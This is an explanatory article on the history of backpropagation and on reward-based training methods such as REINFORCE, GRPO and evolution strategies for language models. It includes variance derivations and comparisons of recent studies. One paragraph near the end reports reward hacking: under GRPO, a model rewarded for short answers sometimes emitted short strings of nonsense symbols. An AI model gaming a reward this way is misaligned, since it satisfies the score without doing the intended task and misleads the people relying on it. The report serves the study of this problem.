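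David Parker in the United States and Yann Le Cun in France published similar methods in 1985. Rumelhart, a psychologist at San Diego, had arrived at his own version in 1982. The 1986 *Nature* paper credits Parker and Le Cun with independently discovering variants of the procedure, but it does not mention Werbos. Werbos told Olazaran that he was not accusing anyone of plagiarism, but believed that the idea had spread from him by word of mouth. He pointed to Charles Smith, who had turned down his proposal to apply the method to neural networks and later helped to finance Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart denied the connection and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication. No document settles the matter, but so many people in different fields had reinvented the calculation that it would not be surprising if Rumelhart had done so too.

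Werbos therefore has the strongest claim to have proposed backpropagation for training neural networks, though it rests more on the papers of 1971 to 1982 than on the thesis. He lacked a result that made other researchers want to use the method. Le Cun, one of the inventors, wrote of the 1986 work, "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

### The 1986 experiments

Geoffrey Hinton was not convinced at first. He later recalled raising two objections when Rumelhart explained the method to him. One was Rosenblatt's problem of identical hidden units, which small random starting weights solve. The other was that gradient descent would get stuck. Experiments were needed to find out whether it would and, more importantly, what the hidden units would learn.

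One experiment used a network with six inputs, each 0 or 1, to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its centre. The pattern 100001 is symmetrical, for example, and 100100 is not. Direct connections from input to output cannot do this, because a single input provides no information about symmetry unless it is combined with its mirror image. Rumelhart and colleagues gave the network two hidden units, and it learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

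The six weights into one of the hidden units were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights in mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so any symmetrical pattern gives a sum of 0. A small negative bias, an adjustable constant added to the sum, then keeps the unit off. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it stays off too. With both hidden units off, the output unit's positive bias turns it on. If the pattern is not symmetrical, one hidden unit receives a positive sum and turns the output unit off.

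This works only because the weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible patterns on one side a different sum that only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. If the weights were all the same size, the pattern 100100 would also give a sum of 0, and the network would classify it as symmetrical. With the learned weights, its sum is 14.2 − 7.2 = 7. The network found this arrangement by gradient descent, from training data that contained only patterns and correct answers.

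The other main experiment tested whether a network could find structure in a set of facts. Rumelhart and colleagues drew up an English and an Italian family tree of the same shape, with 12 people in each. Together the trees contained 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, who is…". The network received a person and one of 12 relationships, and had to turn on the output unit for each correct relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people were both Italian or belonged to the same generation. The signal from the 24 person units had to pass through a layer of only six hidden units.

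After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, the network also gave the right answers for the four left out of training. Four facts are a very small test, and the weights are better evidence of what the network had learned. One of the six hidden units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another responded to a person's generation, and a third to the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had similar patterns of activity. What the network learned about one family could therefore help it answer questions about the other.

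The researchers acknowledged two limitations in the paper. The first was that gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although better settings exist elsewhere. They found this rare in practice, and had met it only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Their explanation was that each added connection gives the weights another direction in which to move, which may open a path to a better setting. The second was that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", though they thought the results made it worth looking for one that was.

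Critics such as Papert were unimpressed. In 1988 he wrote that the demonstrations could easily have been done in 1970, and that a theory built on "toy-sized problems" might not hold at realistic sizes. He was right that the experiments were small. The symmetry network had 17 adjustable numbers, including the biases, and nobody had shown that the method would work with millions.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

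In 1989 Le Cun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from envelopes. It learned from 7,291 images and misread about 5 per cent of 2,007 new ones. The network had more than 64,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights, because it applied the same small sets of weights at many positions in the image. Backpropagation handles such sharing easily by computing a derivative for each place where a weight is used and adding them up. In 1990 Werbos called backpropagation the most widely used tool in the field of neural networks.

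Backpropagation did not yet dominate machine learning as a whole. In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Training them involves no inferior local minima, and the method came with a well-developed theory. The two approaches performed about equally well on handwritten digits. In a comparison that Le Cun and three colleagues published in 1998, their best-known network and a support vector machine each misread 0.8 per cent of the test images when both were trained with extra, artificially distorted examples. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were another strong competitor from 2001. Networks with many layers should have had an advantage on harder problems, but vanishing gradients made them difficult to train. To recognise objects in photographs,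 researchers usually designed the features by hand and trained only a simple classifier on them, much as Rosenblatt had fixed his hidden units and trained the output weights.

The balance changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the annual ImageNet competition. Entrants trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and had five guesses at the category of each test image. The team's entry missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry, which used hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error of about 18 per cent, so averaging accounts for only a small part of the lead.

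Their networks still learned by backpropagation and gradient descent, but with more data, faster computers and several changes to the design, including rectified units. On a smaller set of photographs, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with hyperbolic tangent units. The standard network had about 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors. These chips, designed to draw images for video games, can do thousands of multiplications at once. They suit backpropagation well because the forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another's results.

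### Automatic differentiation and current models

Better software removed another obstacle, the need to write the backward pass by hand. In Werbos's 1990 tutorial, the programmer writes one routine for the forward pass and another for the backward pass, and has to change both whenever the network changes. Werbos advised readers to check the derivatives by altering values slightly and running the program again, because mistakes were easy to make and hard to find. A network with a wrong derivative may still learn, but slowly or badly, so a programmer may blame the method instead of the code.

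Automatic differentiation does this job by computer. The software records the operations in the forward pass, then goes through the record in reverse order, applying a derivative rule for each basic operation, such as addition or multiplication. This is essentially Linnainmaa's procedure, and Bert Speelpenning had written a program to automate it by 1980. For a long time, however, the people who developed such software had little contact with those who trained neural networks. In a 2006 chapter, Werbos compared them to one group that builds aircraft engines and another that builds aircraft bodies.

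Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch, software packages that appeared between about 2008 and 2017, combined automatic differentiation with neural network training. Researchers who use them write only the forward pass, and the software computes the gradients. They can try a new kind of layer without deriving its gradients by hand, as long as the software can differentiate the operations in it. These packages also gave backpropagation an advantage over other training methods, because researchers came to design networks around what the software could train.

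Large language models learn in the same way. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights and was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its 2025 technical report. Backpropagation computed the gradients, which an optimiser called MuonClip used to change the weights. Unlike plain gradient descent, MuonClip combines each gradient with earlier ones and evens out the result, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the change.

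In a later stage, Kimi K2 also learned from rewards for its answers. A reward gives no derivative to send back through the network, so the training procedure used rewards to decide which answers to make more likely and backpropagation to calculate how to change each weight accordingly.

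## How REINFORCE and evolution strategies learn from a single score

A reward measures how good an output was, but not how it should have been different. A network can still learn from rewards if it tries random variations and moves towards the ones that score well. REINFORCE varies the outputs of units, and evolution strategies vary the weights. Neither needs the derivatives of whatever lies between the variation and the reward, so both work with threshold units or outside software. Their updates follow the gradient on average, but a single update can be far from it.

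### REINFORCE for a random unit

REINFORCE is a family of learning rules for networks whose units make random choices. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set it out six years after his work on backpropagation with Rumelhart and Hinton. In the simplest case, a sigmoid unit's usual output becomes a probability, p, and its actual output, y, is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. After the network has acted, every unit receives the same reward, r, and each weight changes by

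Δwⱼ = α(r − b)(y − p)xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the signal on the connection, α is the step size and b is the baseline, a reference value such as the average of recent rewards. If the unit came on and the reward beat the baseline, the weights from its active inputs rise, and the unit becomes more likely to come on for the same input. If the reward fell short, they drop.

To see why this is right on average, take a fixed input. Let R₁ be the average reward when the unit is on and R₀ the average when it is off. The overall average is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. Since the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), the derivative of the average reward with respect to the unit's sum is p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). The average value of (r − b)(y − p) is

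p(R₁ − b)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(R₀ − b)(−p) = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

which is the same. Multiplying by xⱼ gives the derivative for the weight. The baseline cancels, so any value will do as long as it doesn't depend on the unit's current choice.

The baseline affects the variance of the updates. Suppose p is 0.5, the input is 1, and the reward is 11 when the unit is on and 10 when it is off. Without a baseline, the update (for α = 1) is 5.5 when the unit is on and −5 when it is off, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.25 in both cases.

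Noise from the other units' random choices is harder to remove. Suppose the reward is the number of hidden units that are on, each with a probability of 0.5, and the baseline is the average reward. The average update for a unit with an input of 1 is again 0.25, but each other unit randomly adds or subtracts 0.25. With 100 other units, this noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, ten times the average update. Averaging over 100 trials only reduces it to 0.25, the same size as the average update.

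REINFORCE therefore partly answers Minsky's objection to equal shares. Every unit gets the same reward, but the factor y − p isolates the unit's own average effect, given how the others currently behave. If a choice helps as often as it hurts, R₁ equals R₀ and the unit's weights don't change on average until the other units' probabilities change. Williams could not prove that the method ends at a good solution, and in simulations he found it "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

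### Anderson's comparison

Anderson had already tested several rules for training hidden units on a multiplexer task. The network received six bits, two of which specified which of the other four it should output. It had four hidden units and one output unit, which also received the inputs directly. Anderson ran each rule 30 times for 300,000 steps per run, with one pattern per step. Random guessing would have produced about 150,000 errors per run.

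| Rule for the hidden units | Errors per run | Patterns wrong at the end, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1,962 | 0.00 |
| Reward-penalty | 15,725 | 0.01 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 48,754 | 3.36 |
| Guided random search | 103,866 | 13.1 |
| Unguided random search | 115,062 | 17.0 |
| Rosenblatt's scheme | 121,115 | 23.9 |

Anderson called the third rule "associative search with reinforcement prediction", but it uses the formula above, with a baseline that a separate unit predicts from the input. It had not reliably solved the task by the end. The reward-penalty rule solved it reliably, but it made eight times as many errors as backpropagation. After a success, this rule makes the unit's choice more likely, as REINFORCE does, and after a failure it makes the opposite choice slightly more likely.

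The random searches used the score only to compare whole sets of hidden weights. The unguided search drew each new set from scratch, and the guided search drew it from near the best set so far. Rosenblatt's scheme did no better than the output unit could have done alone (about 24 wrong). Anderson used Rosenblatt's probabilities and tuned only the step size, so the scheme might have done better with other settings.

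This was one small task, and Anderson tuned the settings by hand without counting the time it took. A poor baseline may also have hurt the REINFORCE rule's results, because a single unit probably cannot predict the reward accurately on this task. In other ways the test made learning easier for the reward-based rules, since the output unit still learned from the correct answers and each hidden unit had only three others to add noise.

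### Using some of the connections

REINFORCE ignores the network's connections, so a unit's update includes noise from events it could not have influenced. *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment* (Young, 2020) reduces this noise by using the outputs of the next layer. For each value a unit could have taken, the method computes how likely the next units' actual outputs would have been and compares that with their likelihood averaged over the unit's possible values. A value gets more of the reward if it made those outputs more likely. If the outputs were equally likely whatever the unit's value, its weights don't change.

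Young proved that for binary units the resulting gradient estimate never has higher variance than REINFORCE's. The computation is similar to backpropagation's. In a test on handwritten digits, where the only feedback was whether the guess was correct, networks of random units learned significantly faster with this method than with REINFORCE. However, an ordinary network of hyperbolic tangent units that used backpropagation internally did far better than either. The method accounts only for a unit's effect on the next layer, and Young saw no easy way to extend it further without a large increase in computation.

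### Rewards for a language model's words

In the examples so far, REINFORCE replaces backpropagation in the hidden layers, but the two work together when a language model learns from rewards. The model's hidden units are deterministic, and only the choice of the next token is random. Williams's article covers this arrangement too. For the chosen token, y − p is 1 minus its probability, and for every other token it is minus that token's probability. These numbers, multiplied by r − b, replace the error at the output, and backpropagation divides the credit among the weights.

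The hidden units therefore add no noise. The remaining noise has two sources. One is the sampling of words, and the other is giving every word in an answer the same credit although some helped more than others, which is a temporal credit assignment problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It divides each reward's difference from the baseline by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

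### Evolution strategies and their variance

Williams also derived a rule for a unit that draws its output y from a normal distribution with mean μ:

Δμ = α(r − b)(y − μ).

If every weight is a random draw of this kind, the result is essentially an evolution strategy. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the first evolution strategies in Germany, well before REINFORCE. A modern version makes N copies of the network, where N is the population size. It adds a different perturbation, σεᵢ, to the weights of each copy. Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. If copy i scores Rᵢ, the update is

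w ← w + (α / Nσ) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b)εᵢ.

For small perturbations, a copy's score is approximately R(w) + σ(g · ε), where g is the gradient of the score and g · ε is the sum of each derivative times its perturbation. The constant R(w) contains no information about direction, but dividing it by a small σ would turn it into a lot of noise, so the baseline removes it. Each trial then contributes (g · ε)ε to the estimate. For weight j, this is

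gⱼεⱼ² + εⱼ Σₖ gₖεₖ, summed over every k other than j.

The average of εⱼ² is 1, so the first term averages gⱼ, the correct derivative. The second term averages zero and is noise from all the other perturbations. The first term has a variance of 2gⱼ², and the second has a variance equal to the sum of the other squared derivatives. Together they come to gⱼ² + |g|², where |g|² is the squared length of the gradient. Adding this up over d weights and averaging over N trials gives

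total variance = (d + 1)|g|² / N.

The loss gradient in the worked example of backpropagation was (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.125). Suppose one trial perturbs the four weights in the proportions (1, −1, 1, 1). The loss then changes at a rate of −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125, so the estimated gradient is (−0.125, 0.125, −0.125, −0.125). The second and fourth signs are wrong because the loss fell overall, so all four perturbations get credit, including the two that pushed it up. A small step against this estimate would still reduce the loss, but by much less than a step of the same length against the true gradient.

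By this formula, the noise is about as large as the gradient when there are as many trials as weights. With 3 billion weights and 30 trials, the total variance is 100 million times the squared length of the gradient, so the typical error is 10,000 times as long as the gradient.

### Thirty trials for billions of weights

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained deep networks with evolution strategies and roughly matched reinforcement learning on control tasks and games. The method needed more experience, but it was easy to spread over many machines because they had to exchange only scores. Each machine could regenerate the others' perturbations from the same random seeds. The networks had at most a few million weights, and researchers generally assumed that the method would not work for much larger ones.

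Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless used an evolution strategy to tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, with a population size of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best reinforcement-learning baseline. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, whereas the reinforcement-learning settings were tuned separately for each one.

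A later test suggests that the baselines were too weak. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown were:

| Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
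| GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |

Abdi and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached during training, which makes both methods look better but is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference for GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four tasks, usually by a few points.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got a result more favourable to evolution strategies. After 300 updates to Qwen3-4B, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, for example by 78.6 to 74.5 per cent on Countdown. After 100 updates, it was ahead on three tasks but well behind on chemistry questions. However, if each perturbed copy answered the full batch of 200 questions, as the listed settings imply, the 300 updates required 1.8 million answers, against about 32,000 for GRPO. GRPO also needs backward passes, but their extra computation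 offsets only a small part of that difference.

There is less evidence on reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for keeping its answers close in length to the shortest correct ones. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the penalty for departing from the original model was large enough. It never did this when trained with the evolution strategy, which used no penalty. The comparison covers only one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting.

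*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu's study, found that the evolution strategy has an advantage over reinforcement learning when a model gets several attempts at a question. On school mathematics problems, the two methods typically did equally well with two attempts, and the evolution strategy did better with more. The evolution strategy seems to preserve a wider range of answers. The pattern also held for models with up to 32 billion weights, although these were compared with models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning.

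### Why so few trials can be enough

Even if evolution strategies only match GRPO, the variance formula makes it surprising that 30 trials work at all. Qiu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning a language model may depend on only a few effective directions in weight space. The formula includes noise in every direction, but noise does lasting harm only in directions where the score curves. On a slope, random errors up and down cancel over many updates. At the top of a ridge, an error either way lowers the score. Where the score is flat, errors make no difference. If the score curved in only 1,000 directions, the harmful part of the variance with 30 trials would be about 33 times the squared length of the gradient, instead of 100 million times. Small steps over a few hundred updates could average out that much noise.

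Hoy and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. After training on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, in an almost perpendicular direction. The squared distance grew in proportion to the number of updates, as it does in a random walk. This alone doesn't prove that few directions matter, since noise would also dominate the movement if the score sloped gently in every direction. Mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions gives better evidence. Accuracy stayed about level or changed smoothly all the way from one set to the other, so most of the extra distance made little difference to the task.

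Training with an evolution strategy could still damage a model's other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in succession, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that with the evolution strategy, accuracy on an older task kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped, to about 10 per cent below its best level. With GRPO, accuracy on the older task stayed stable. A larger population size, N, would reduce the drift in the model's weights, because the squared length of the drift is inversely proportional to N.

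### Training from scratch with a million trials

Large populations are slow on ordinary hardware because each copy of the network has its own weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices. In the simplest case, these are a column and a row of random numbers, so perturbing a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. All the copies share the main multiplication by the original weights, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. The combined update can be more complex than any single perturbation because it adds up many different ones. For models with billions of weights, EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

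Their largest population was 1,048,576, compared with a maximum of 1,440 that they report for Salimans and colleagues (Qiu and colleagues give 10,000). They used this largest population to train a small language model from scratch with only 8-bit integers, for which ordinary gradients are not available. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation.

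The comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies are the better training method, because the two networks had different designs. The first was a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, and the second was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. The Transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent, without the adaptive optimisers that developers normally use. Both methods used the same amount of text per update, but the evolution strategy took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

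EGGROLL used compute more efficiently in fine-tuning. A recurrent model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL, and 23 per cent when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. Using a recurrent model helped EGGROLL, because such models leave more memory free for running many copies at once. On Qwen models, which are Transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

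The experiments from scratch are also relevant to the idea of a few effective directions, because the integer model learned much less from the same data with a population of 2 than with large populations. In fine-tuning, 30 trials are enough, perhaps because the network already has most of the abilities it needs.
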